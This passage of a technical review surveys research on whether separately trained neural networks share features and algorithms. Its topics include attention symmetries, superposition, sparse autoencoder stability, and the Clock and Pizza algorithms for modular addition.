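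Attention heads have another kind of freedom. A head decides how strongly one token should draw on another by computing

x·W_Q·W_Kᵀ·yᵀ,

where x and y are the two tokens' activations, and W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key weights. For any invertible matrix U, replacing W_Q with W_Q·Uᵀ and W_K with W_K·U⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged. The weights that carry information out of the head have the same freedom. If we average the weights of two heads without first aligning these internal axes, we can ruin both heads even if they compute the same thing.

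How much freedom there is depends on how the model encodes the order of the tokens, as Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, prove. Many recent language models use rotary encoding, which inserts a rotation R between the query and key weights:

x·W_Q·R·W_Kᵀ·yᵀ.

R rotates the head's coordinates in pairs, by angles that depend on how far apart the tokens are. U now cancels only if it commutes with R, so it can only rotate and rescale each pair. In a head with 64 coordinates, this leaves U with 64 free parameters instead of 4,096. R does not restrict the output side of the head.

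Tran and colleagues tested how much these maps matter by retraining the first attention layer of six-layer vision and text models from new random weights, with the other layers frozen. Reordering the heads alone left 62% to 91% of the original loss barrier, and also aligning the axes inside each head left only 7% to 12%. These models share all their other layers, so the results show that the internal maps matter but are only weak evidence about fully separate runs.

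When the researchers retrained entire models, they found linear mode connectivity only on small datasets, not on ImageNet or any of three large text datasets. They caution that the search may have missed a better alignment. The method they describe aligns the attention and feed-forward layers without rotating the residual stream, which could be one reason for the failures.

Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) found in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* that permutations alone were enough to connect mixture-of-experts layers, which contain several subnetworks and a gate that sets how much each contributes.

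### When should separate runs share the same axes?

*Contravariance Theory* gives conditions under which two networks that match up to a linear map must also match unit by unit. The argument relies on the bend each ReLU creates where its unit switches on. Suppose layer A has units x1 and x2, layer B has the same information rotated by 45 degrees, and the inputs can now be positive or negative. The layer after A can bend only along the lines x1 = 0 and x2 = 0, while the layer after B can bend only along x1 = x2 and x1 = −x2. An invertible linear map cannot move a bend, so the next layers cannot match up to a linear map, even though A and B do.

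It follows that if two networks match up to a linear map in two adjacent layers, measured before the ReLU, every *used* unit in the first of those layers must have a counterpart. A unit is used if some inputs switch it on and others switch it off, and if the next layer gives it some weight. The theorem guarantees that

share of matched units ≥ m/d,

where d is the width of the layer and m is the smallest number of used units with which a network of this design can solve the task. If a task needs 400 units, at least 78% of the units in a layer of 512 must match. In a layer 32 times as wide, the guarantee drops to 2.4%, so poor matches in very wide networks don't contradict the theory.

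A further theorem shows that if two networks match at the last layer up to a linear map, and neither has redundant units, then their earlier layers must also match unit by unit, apart from rare exceptions. This would explain why networks that solve the same hard task end up with the same axes.

Real networks satisfy the assumptions only approximately, and the version of the theorem for approximate matches can be very weak. Its error term contains the square of the product of one constant per layer. If each constant were 2, ten layers would multiply the squared error by about a million. The paper leaves calculating the constants for real networks and measuring m/d to future work, though it argues that m/d is probably not tiny because larger models continue to perform better.

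The theory's supporting evidence shows that the matches are incomplete. It reproduces measurements by Thobani and colleagues from separate runs of a network similar to AlexNet. A linear map accurately predicted one run's values from the other's before each ReLU, but was much less accurate after it. If the units had matched one to one before the ReLU, they would have matched just as well afterward.

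For transformers, the theory predicts matching units in the feed-forward layers and matching heads in the attention layers, but only a linear match in the residual stream. This is consistent with needing a rotation to align residual streams. The theory does not explain why de Varda and colleagues found a slight preference for unit axes. That preference may depend on the optimizer rather than the task.

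Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, ask a weaker question: when does training lead to the same representation up to a rotation? They call a representation *statistically identifiable* if repeated training gives the same result up to some simple class of maps. For two trained networks with representations f and g, this means that some map h in the class satisfies

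‖f(x) − h(g(x))‖ ≤ ε

for practically every input x, where ε is a tolerance.

Suppose two networks give the same outputs and their later layers preserve all distances between nearby activations. The distances in the outputs then determine the distances in the hidden layer, so the two hidden layers can differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a shift. Nelson and colleagues prove that this still holds approximately if the later layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, with a tolerance proportional to √(2L + L²). That expression is 0.46 when L is 0.1 and 1.73 when L is 1. The result gives no information about unit axes because it doesn't use the hidden layer's own nonlinearity.

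Even so, the data may determine a set of axes. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for axes along which the activations vary as independently of one another as possible. Nelson and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, after ICA is applied to each network separately, the networks' activations differ only in the order and sign of the axes. These shared axes need not match the individual units of either network.

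Recurring axes need not correspond to real properties of the world either. For example, every run might find the same axis, but that axis might blend an object's size with its distance. *Structural identifiability* is the stronger requirement that the representation recover the properties that generated the data. To prove it, Nelson and colleagues also have to assume that those properties vary independently and that the process turning them into data doesn't distort distances between points much.

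They then measured how closely they could align pairs of models trained from different seeds. The table gives the average distance remaining between the two representations after alignment, as a share of the representation's diameter.

| Models | Best reordering | ICA | Best rotation | Best linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

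The best rotation removes about a third of the error left by reordering for Pythia and almost half for ResNet-18. ICA achieves 25% and 40% of that improvement, respectively, without any information about how the two networks correspond. Rotated axes therefore explain a considerable part of the mismatch between units. But more than half the error remains after the best rotation, so these networks, like Godfrey and colleagues', are not just rotated copies of each other. The remaining error could come from features that only one run has learned, or from shared features that lie at different angles to one another in the two networks.

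## What if networks pack the same features into their units differently?

Superposition could explain some of the mismatch that remains between two networks after the best rotation. If a layer represents more features than it has units, the features can't all be at right angles, and two training runs may produce different overlaps between them.

### How a layer can hold more features than units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this kind of packing in very small networks. They trained each network to squeeze a list of features x into a smaller number of units h and then to reconstruct the list:

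h = W·x, reconstruction = ReLU(Wᵀ·h + b).

In the smallest case, one unit stores two features with weights 1 and −1. The unit has the value x1 − x2. If b is zero, the reconstruction is ReLU(x1 − x2) for the first feature and ReLU(x2 − x1) for the second.

| Features (x1, x2) | Value of the unit | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) |
| (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | (0, 0.5) |
| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.3 | (0.3, 0) |

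The reconstruction is perfect when only one feature is present and bad when both are. If each feature is present in 10% of inputs, independently of the other, both are present in only 1%. Storing both is then better than dropping one, which would cause errors in 10% of inputs. This would not hold if both features were nearly always present. The ReLU is also necessary, because without it the first input in the table would be reconstructed as (0.8, −0.8).

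Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with two units and five features of unequal importance. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with a value of 1 adds about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) to the reading for each neighbour, an effect they call interference. When the interference is small, a negative bias b followed by the ReLU can remove it. They thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

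### The permutation score depends on the packing

Suppose networks A and B each store four features in two units as opposite pairs, but pair them differently.

| Network | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | x1 − x2 | x3 − x4 |
| B | x1 − x3 | x2 − x4 |

With a ReLU, either network can reconstruct any feature that occurs alone. But if the features are independent and vary equally, each unit of A has a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5 with each unit of B, and the permutation correlation is 0.5. No rotation of B's units can raise that average. Even the best linear map from A's units explains only half the variance of B's, because the difference between a network's two units is the same in A and B, while the sums are uncorrelated.

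Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, derived the general rule. Let Z hold the features, with one row per input and one column per feature. Each network has a mixing matrix, M_A or M_B, whose columns list how much of each feature goes into each unit, so the networks' activations are Z·M_A and Z·M_B. Longon and colleagues assume that the features are *whitened*, meaning uncorrelated and scaled so that ZᵀZ is the identity matrix. They also scale every unit to the same variance. The correlations between A's units and B's are then

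(Z·M_A)ᵀ·(Z·M_B) = M_Aᵀ·(ZᵀZ)·M_B = M_Aᵀ·M_B.

Z no longer appears, so the permutation score depends only on how much the two networks' mixtures overlap. The score reaches 1 only if both networks' units contain the same mixtures. If a unit in A holds one feature and its partner in B mixes that feature equally with two others, their correlation is 1/√3, or about 0.58.

The alignment score can then be much lower, even though the networks have learned the same features. If each of 100 units is a random mixture of the same 1,000 features, a unit's correlation with its best partner in the other network is typically about 0.08. Trained networks usually score higher. Jordan and colleagues typically found a correlation of 0.4 between aligned units, so either a few strong features account for much of the activity in those layers or separately trained networks pack their features in similar ways.

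### Does extracting the features first reveal a match?

One remedy is to recover the features from each network's activations and compare those instead of the units. Longon and colleagues prove that the permutation score would then be exactly 1 if both networks contain the same features, each input contains only a few of them, the mixing matrices map different sparse combinations of features to different activations, and the recovery is exact.

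Researchers approximate the recovery with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites a layer's activations h as

z = TopK(W_enc·h + b_enc), reconstruction of h = W_dec·z + b_dec.

The list z has more entries than the layer has units. One common design uses TopK, which keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each entry of z is a *latent*, and its column in W_dec is its direction in the layer. Training mainly minimizes the reconstruction error, and researchers hope that each latent will represent one feature.

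Longon and colleagues first tried this on synthetic data with 64 known features, each present in 10% of inputs. They trained pairs of small networks with 8, 16 or 32 units from different seeds. The weights of these networks directly show the mix of features in each unit. Among the features that both networks represented, almost every unit's mix had a correlation below 0.5 with that of its best match in the other network, so separate runs had packed the same features differently.

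They then trained an SAE with 64 latents on each network and compared the latents by soft matching, which extends permutation correlation to layers of unequal size. In networks with 16 or 32 units, the latents scored far higher than the units. The networks with 32 units represented nearly all 64 features, and their latents' score approached 1. With 8 units, the score fell. Longon and colleagues suspect that those two networks had few features in common. If so, the score should have fallen, because a good method should not find agreement between networks that represent different things.

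The results for real networks are harder to interpret. Longon and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet50s and pairs of vision transformers on ImageNet and compared them on its 50,000 validation images. In the transformers, the SAE latents matched better than the units in both layers tested, especially the deeper one. In ResNet50, they matched better in a deep layer but worse in an intermediate one. The researchers suggest that the intermediate layer's features may be simple enough to have their own units, so the SAE's errors outweigh its benefits. That is plausible, but nobody knows the layer's true features, and the SAEs may have found different features in the two networks.

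They also tried linear regression, and one network's latents usually predicted the other's units better than the first network's units did. ResNet50's latents also predicted one person's brain responses to photographs 13.9% better than its units did, and the vision transformer's latents did so 3.5% better. But predicting one network's latents from the other's worked less well than predicting units from units, except in the toy networks with 32 units. The researchers attribute this to errors in both SAEs adding up. Whatever the cause, prediction would have been nearly perfect if the SAEs had cleanly recovered the same features from both networks.

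### CKA also depends on the packing

CKA, the similarity score that ignores rotation, might seem to avoid the problem because it doesn't pair units. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, show that it doesn't. For whitened features and many inputs, linear CKA becomes

CKA ≈ Tr(G_A·G_B) / √(Tr(G_A²) · Tr(G_B²)),

where G_A = M_A·M_Aᵀ and G_B = M_B·M_Bᵀ are the networks' *Gram matrices*, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Each entry of a Gram matrix measures how much the directions of two features overlap. CKA therefore compares which features overlap in each network, and by how much. In the example with four features, A overlaps feature 1 with 2 while B overlaps it with 3, and CKA is 0.5.

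Liu and colleagues worked out what to expect if two networks each pack the same n features into m units at random. If the mixing weights follow a bell curve, CKA is about

m / (m + n + 1),

which is close to m/n when m is much smaller than n. With 100 units and 1,000 features, this gives 100/1,101, or about 0.09, although the two networks represent identical features. Nor does the low score mean that the features are lost. A rough rule is that one can recover sparse features if m is larger than k·ln(n/k), where k is the number of features present in each input. For k = 10 this is about 46, so 100 units could be enough, although the exact threshold may differ by a constant factor.

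Two layers of 100 units with no features in common would also score about 0.09 on a test set of 1,000 inputs, because of the upward bias that Gröger and colleagues found. With few inputs, it could therefore be hard to tell identical features from unrelated ones.

Different amounts of compression can even reverse the order of the scores. The next table applies Liu and colleagues' reasoning to two pairs of networks in which every network represents 1,000 features.

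| Pair | Features in common | Units in each network | Expected CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 300 and 100 | 0.14 |
| Second | 700 | 300 and 300 | 0.16 |

The second pair has fewer features in common but a higher CKA, because the small network in the first pair has to overlap its features more. Liu and colleagues found such *rank inversions* in simulations where the networks shared between 70% and 100% of their features. The finding that wide networks have more similar representations than narrow ones could therefore partly reflect less crowded packing instead of more shared features.

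These calculations assume that the two packings are unrelated, which is an extreme case. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that networks of similar design may pack features in related ways. The two ResNet-18s that Bansal and colleagues stitched together had a CKA of at least 0.35, far above what random packing of many equally strong features would produce. The theory shows that networks with identical features can have low CKA, but it doesn't establish how much of the mismatch between real networks comes from packing.

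Liu and colleagues looked for the effect in DINO and CLIP, two pretrained vision models. In most of 1,260 comparisons between layers, one layer's SAE latents predicted the other layer's activations better than the first layer's raw activations did. However, the researchers had trained each pair of SAEs to reconstruct both layers' activations from either layer's. This training included the task used in the test, so the latents could have done better even without superposition.

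### Sparse autoencoders have their own seeds

Comparing two networks through SAEs raises the same question, because each SAE also starts from random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on one network with the same data in the same order, changing only the SAE's seed. They paired latents across SAEs using the assignment algorithm that Ainsworth and colleagues had used to align units. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

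By this rule, two SAEs on a layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and two on a layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine Pythia SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the others. Many of these were not noise. For example, one fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well when it would fire.

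Later studies found that the share depends heavily on the set-up. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs at each of three values of k on a small Pythia model. Both studies compared only decoder directions, again with a threshold of 0.7, and let several latents match the same partner.

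| Study | Network | Latents | k | Latents that recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 64 | 75% on average in any other SAE |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 64 | 64% in both other SAEs |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 128 | 56% in both other SAEs |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 256 | 3% in both other SAEs |

The layer in Pythia-70M has only 512 dimensions, so a description that uses 256 latents at a time is hardly sparse. The theory guarantees recovery only for sparse features, which may explain the sharp drop in the last row. Most latents in that SAE also rarely or never fired, but even among the active ones, only about 16% recurred.

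When latents do recur, they usually seem to be the same feature. Lim and colleagues found that matched latents fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90 for k = 64 and 128, while the second-best match had almost no correlation. They could also predict fairly well, from a single SAE, which latents would recur. To their surprise, latents whose directions had close neighbours in the same SAE recurred more often than isolated ones.

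Two SAEs can reconstruct activations about equally well without learning the same features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data from Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. One design, trained on 5 million tokens, reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference but shared only 2% of its latents with it by Paulo and Belrose's rule. When trained on 50 million tokens, it shared 29%. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will eventually agree if training reaches the best solution and all the best solutions contain the same features. Whether real activations meet the second condition is disputed.

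### Is there one right list of features?

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed list, that such sums remain distinguishable, and that the inputs cover the possible combinations well. Under these assumptions, they prove that the list is unique in the sense that any shorter list describing every activation exactly would need at least 2K directions for some inputs.

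To see why, suppose someone's window looks onto a tree by a sidewalk. A single word for "tree by a sidewalk" would save effort on most days, but they would need a second word meaning "without the sidewalk" to describe a tree on its own. Separate words for the tree and the sidewalk work better over the whole range of scenes.

According to their theory, an SAE with too few latents to represent every feature should recover the most common ones first. SAEs of different sizes would then share common features and differ mainly in the rare ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two large models that turn text into vectors. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents, about 70% of the latents had matches in all five larger SAEs, the largest of which had 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their latents, compared with at most 15% for principal component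 analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance. These results are evidence that SAE latents are not arbitrary, but they come from comparing SAEs trained on the same model, so they don't show whether separate models share features.

Gerasimov and colleagues offer an explanation for the latents that don't recur. The directions of these unstable latents lie mostly in a smaller subspace of the layer's space, and that subspace is much the same from seed to seed. Two SAEs can therefore find the same subspace and divide it up differently, just as two networks can. Removing unstable latents also harmed the language model's predictions less than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for their firing less often. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned fragments of words in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable ones.

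An SAE is therefore more reliable for finding a network's main features than for listing all its features. If two networks' SAEs differ mostly in rare latents with little effect, the difference may come from the SAEs rather than the networks.

### Do different language models arrange their features alike?

The decoder directions of SAEs trained on different networks can't be compared directly, because each network has its own units. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) first paired latents that fired on the same tokens. They discarded pairs that responded mainly to things like punctuation, pairs whose strongest examples had no word in common, and pairs in which several latents shared a partner. About 20% of the pairs typically remained. The researchers then asked whether the two models arrange the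 paired latents' directions in the same way.

Matched latents from middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B scored 0.70 on a version of canonical correlation analysis, which allows any linear map between the two arrangements. Randomly paired latents scored 0.009. The researchers matched latents by when they fired and scored them by their directions, so the matching doesn't guarantee a high score. Liu and colleagues' calculation assumes that networks pack their shared features independently of each other, and this result is good evidence that these two models do not.

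The arrangements are far from identical, however. A second measure, which compares the distances between features in one model with those in the other, gave only 0.195, though this was still well above the score for random pairs. If the features are spaced differently in the two models, they also overlap differently, as the packing explanation predicts.

Some groups of related features matched especially well. In two Pythia models of different sizes, 24 latents for emotions scored 0.83 on the first measure, compared with 0.15 when shuffled. Latents for countries scored 0.72 in the Pythia models but only 0.39 in two Gemma models, where the difference from shuffled pairs was not statistically significant. Lan and colleagues calculated all these scores after discarding the large majority of latents.

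### Training one dictionary on several models

Another approach trains a single SAE on several networks at once, so the latents don't have to be paired afterward. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) did this for three vision models: DinoV2, SigLIP and a vision transformer (ViT) trained on ImageNet. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share 6,144 latents. Each training step encodes one model's activations and reconstructs those of all three from the resulting latents, so each latent has to be useful for every model.

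More than 1,000 latents fired about equally often in all three models. But a latent could fire on 500 image patches in each model and still represent different things, if the patches were different each time. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore also measured how often a latent fired on the same patch in all three models. This happened in 50% to 80% of cases for roughly the 100 most important latents, which included latents for colours, curves and dogs' faces. The proportion was lower for less important latents.

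These latents are good candidates for shared features, but the method is biased towards finding them, because the training objective rewards latents that help reconstruct all three models and may miss features that only one model represents. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses this by dividing the dictionary into one shared part and a private part for each model, with a learned gate that assigns latents to these parts.

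Thasarathan and colleagues also compared the joint dictionary with SAEs trained on each model separately. Only 23% of the joint dictionary's latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5 in the SigLIP SAE, 26% in the DinoV2 SAE and 38% in the ViT SAE. They conclude that joint training finds concepts that separate training may miss. But SAEs trained separately on the same model often learn different latents too, so some of the difference may come from random seeds.

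### Can poor unit matching still be evidence of different features?

Poor matching between units is, on its own, only weak evidence that two networks represent different features, because we would also expect it if the networks packed the same features into their units differently. It is stronger evidence in layers where superposition is unlikely, such as early layers with a few simple features that are present in most images.

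Comparing SAE latents is a better test if it includes a baseline from a single network. Suppose two SAEs trained on network A with different seeds match on 42% of their latents when the latents are paired by activations. If an SAE for A matches one for B on 40%, switching networks has added almost nothing to the mismatch. If they match on only 10%, B probably lacks many of A's features, or represents them in a form that the SAE can't isolate.

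The SAEs in the baseline need independent starting weights. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the apparent stability of one SAE design to shared initialization. If shared initialization inflated the baseline, the two networks would look more different than they are.

Researchers can also test whether a network lacks a particular feature. Thasarathan and colleagues found latents that fired only for DinoV2, including some for lines that converge toward a vanishing point. To test whether SigLIP lacks such a feature, one could train a detector on SigLIP's activations and check whether it can predict when the DinoV2 latent fires on new images. The detector should be nonlinear, because a linear one can fail to separate features in superposition. But it should be simple, since a powerful detector could compute the vanishing point from other information in the layer.

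## Can networks run the same algorithm with no matching units?

Two networks can solve a task in the same way even if neither contains the other's features. The clearest cases are small networks that learn arithmetic, because researchers have worked out most of what they compute. Here, "mechanism" means the algorithm a network runs. Lubana and colleagues instead use the word for the set of input properties a network relies on.

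### Strong and weak universality

The universality hypothesis of Olah and colleagues covers circuits as well as features. A main example is the curve detectors in an early layer of InceptionV1, each of which responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels at a particular orientation. The network builds them from simpler curve and line detectors, and later layers use them to detect circles and spirals. Other image networks also have curve detectors, but Olah and colleagues had not yet shown that the circuit recurs too. To show this, they wanted to find matching features in several layers of each network, connected by the same pattern of weights.

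In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish two versions of the universality hypothesis. *Strong universality* means that all networks trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. *Weak universality* means that they follow the same underlying principles, but each network implements them with its own, somewhat arbitrary, features and circuits. Weak universality can hold even if no units match.

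### Adding numbers on a circle

In modular addition, a network receives two whole numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1 and returns the remainder of a + b after division by p. A 12-hour clock does this with p = 12. Three hours after 10 o'clock, the hour hand is 300° + 90° = 390° clockwise from 12, which is the same position as 30°, or 1 o'clock.

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer trained on this task with p = 113 had learned a similar method. It places each number t on a circle at the angle 2πkt/p and represents it by the cosine and sine of that angle. The whole number k is the *frequency*, the number of times the angles go around the circle as t runs through all its values. The network combines the values for a and b into the cosine and sine for a + b, then gives each possible answer c the score

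cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The score is 1 when c is the correct answer and lower otherwise. But with a single frequency and p = 59, some wrong answer always scores 0.994. If the network adds the scores for frequencies 5 and 8, the best wrong answer averages 0.84 across the two, because an answer that is close on one circle is usually further away on the other. Trained networks therefore tend to use several frequencies, often between three and eight.

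It hardly matters which ones they use. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, prove that if a network adds up the scores for m randomly chosen frequencies, the correct answer beats every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > (2·ln p − 2·ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough for p = 59 and nine for p = 5,900. Almost any handful of frequencies works, so the random seed can determine which ones a network learns.

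### The same algorithm with zero correlation

Suppose that p = 59, network A uses only frequency 5, and network B uses only frequency 8. For a unit of each that responds to a alone, the product of the two responses is

cos(2π·5a/59) · cos(2π·8a/59) = ½ · [cos(2π·3a/59) + cos(2π·13a/59)].

As a runs from 0 to 58, each cosine on the right takes its values from 59 evenly spaced points around a circle, so it adds up to zero. The two units are therefore uncorrelated. Real units in these networks usually respond to both inputs, roughly as

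cos(2πfa/p + φ) + cos(2πfb/p + φ),

where f is the frequency and φ is a phase that differs from unit to unit. Over all pairs of inputs, units with frequencies 5 and 8 are still uncorrelated, whatever their phases. The ReLU introduces a slight correlation, but it stays below 0.01. Permutation alignment would therefore give a score near zero, although A and B run the same algorithm.

Rotating the layer's pre-ReLU activations doesn't help either, because no weighted sum of B's pre-ReLU activations correlates with any of A's. Extracting the features before comparing the networks would only confirm that they differ. Only the last of the four readings of "the same features" applies to these two networks.

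Relabelling the numbers turns one network into the other. Since 5 × 37 = 185 = 3 × 59 + 8, multiplying every number by 37 (modulo 59) makes A's units behave like units with frequency 8. Sums remain correct because 37a + 37b = 37(a + b). This relabelling is a symmetry of the task, not of the network. Permutation alignment can't find the correspondence because it reorders hidden units without changing what the inputs mean.

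McCracken and colleagues relabel the inputs separately for each unit so that its frequency becomes 1, which makes units from networks of different designs look alike. But a single relabelling usually can't match whole networks that use several frequencies. With p = 59 there are 29 distinct frequencies and 23,751 ways to choose four of them. Relabelling can turn a set of four into at most 29 sets, including itself, so the sets fall into 819 families that no relabelling connects. Networks from different families use the same algorithm, but no symmetry of the task turns one into the other.

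If two runs each chose four of the 29 frequencies at random, they would share none about 53% of the time. On average, about 14% of one network's frequencies would also appear in the other. Units with a shared frequency could match well if both networks had units with many different phases.

Networks share more frequencies when fewer are available. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained networks with p = 31, which leaves only 15 frequencies. CKA between first-layer activations was 0.57 for two seeds under the reference training rule and 0.74 for two seeds under an alternative rule that made networks depend on more frequencies. It was 0.69 between a network trained with one rule and a network trained with the other, which is higher than for two seeds under the reference rule.

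McCracken and colleagues report that networks with one hidden layer and a separate input for each number use every frequency. Adding another layer, or a trainable table that first turns each number into a vector, reduces the number of frequencies to a handful. For a class of tasks that includes modular addition with odd p, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves that the units spread evenly over all frequencies and phases as width goes to infinity. Two such networks would contain the same mix of units, and their permutation correlation would approach 1. This correlation could therefore range from near 0 to near 1 across designs that all add numbers on circles.

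### From addition to other group operations

Modular addition is one example of a *group*, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third (plus a few further conditions). Another is the set of 120 ways to reorder five objects, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other. Chughtai and colleagues trained fully connected networks and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds each, and proposed one algorithm for all of them:

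1. Turn the elements a and b into matrices that multiply in the same way as the elements combine.
2. Multiply the two matrices.
3. Score each possible answer c by multiplying the result by the matrix for the inverse of c and adding up the diagonal entries. The total is highest when c is correct.

A *representation* of a group is a suitable way of turning its elements into matrices. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and each frequency gives a different representation.

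In one network trained on reorderings of five objects, 119 of the 128 hidden units used a representation of the reorderings as 4 × 4 matrices. Seven encoded only whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps, and two were never active. Removing the part of the hidden activity that corresponds to the product of the 4 × 4 matrices raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than guessing.

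Across 50 seeds, the networks learned these two representations most often, but some learned others, and the number of representations per network also varied. No run learned the six-dimensional one. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that their results support weak but not strong universality. They still saw promise in Olah and colleagues' idea of a periodic table of features, which would list the available features even if no single network used them all.

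*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recreated the same set-up for reorderings of five and six objects and found a different algorithm. Before the ReLU, each input's contribution to almost every unit took only a few distinct values. Each value corresponded to a *coset*, such as all the reorderings that put object 2 in position 4. Some units output zero when the combined reordering belongs to a particular coset and output a positive value for some of the reorderings outside it. For five objects, there are 25 combinations of object and position, which together identify each of the 120 reorderings.

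The two teams studied the same kind of network, and both supported their explanations with interventions. If researchers can disagree this much about one kind of network, finding that two networks fit the same description is limited evidence that they run the same algorithm.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses a stricter test, turning an explanation into a proof of the network's accuracy. The method builds an idealized network from the explanation and calculates how far it scores correct answers above wrong ones. It then puts an upper bound on how much the real network's scores differ from the idealized ones. An explanation that misses something important gives a weak guarantee or none. The paper reports that gaps in the coset explanation prevented a short proof, while the paper's own explanation gave useful guarantees for most of the trained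 networks.

### Clock and Pizza

Even for modular addition, two networks can use the same frequencies but run different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed at a constant value. They concluded that the first adds angles, as Nanda and colleagues had described, and called this algorithm the Clock.

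The second network, they argued, runs an algorithm they called the Pizza. It averages the two points for a and b, which gives a point inside the circle, and works out the answer from that point's direction. The score for c becomes

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The first factor, which the Clock's score lacks, shrinks as a and b move toward opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs (1, 7), (2, 8) and (3, 9) all average to the centre, so the average can't distinguish their sums, which are 8, 10 and 0. The Pizza needs other frequencies to handle such pairs.

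Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. *Gradient symmetry* measures how similarly small changes to the representations of a and b affect the scores, with 1 meaning identical effects. *Distance irrelevance* is near 0 if the correct answer's score depends mainly on a − b, and higher otherwise.

| Network | Gradient symmetry | Distance irrelevance | Accuracy with three circles kept |
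|---|---|---|---|
| Constant attention (Pizza) | 0.99 | 0.17 | 91.4% |
| Ordinary attention (Clock) | 0.33 | 0.85 | 100% |

Gradually varying the strength of attention made networks switch fairly sharply from one algorithm to the other. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock algorithm.

Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones, met the researchers' strict criterion for placing numbers on circles. Some of the others placed them along Lissajous-like curves, which result from plotting waves of different frequencies against each other. These networks may therefore use the same sines and cosines, combined differently.

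### Are they one algorithm after all?

McCracken and colleagues argue that Clocks, Pizzas and ordinary fully connected networks all run an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that a number's remainders after division by 7 and 13 determine its remainder after division by 91. If the remainders are 3 for 7 and 10 for 13, the remainder for 91 must be 10. Each smaller remainder limits the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and the two sets share only one number below 91.

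A unit with frequency f switches on for a range of answers that lie close together on the circle for that frequency. McCracken and colleagues call this range an *approximate coset*. Different frequencies give different ranges, and the correct answer gets the most combined support across them.

The tests covered fully connected networks and transformers with one to four layers. Replacing the first-layer units with fitted waves generally preserved accuracy. Later layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b, but those of fully connected networks did not. With p = 66, which has several factors, networks tended to use frequencies that produce exact cosets, as expected if they approximate the theorem.

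Much the same team went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) and argued that the Clock does not arise in practice. They analysed the networks trained by Zhong and colleagues, grouping the units by frequency. In both the supposed Clock and Pizza networks, two directions explained more than 99% of a group's variance before the ReLU, and the activations formed the disc expected of a Pizza. Both networks also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which was supposed to distinguish a Pizza from a Clock.

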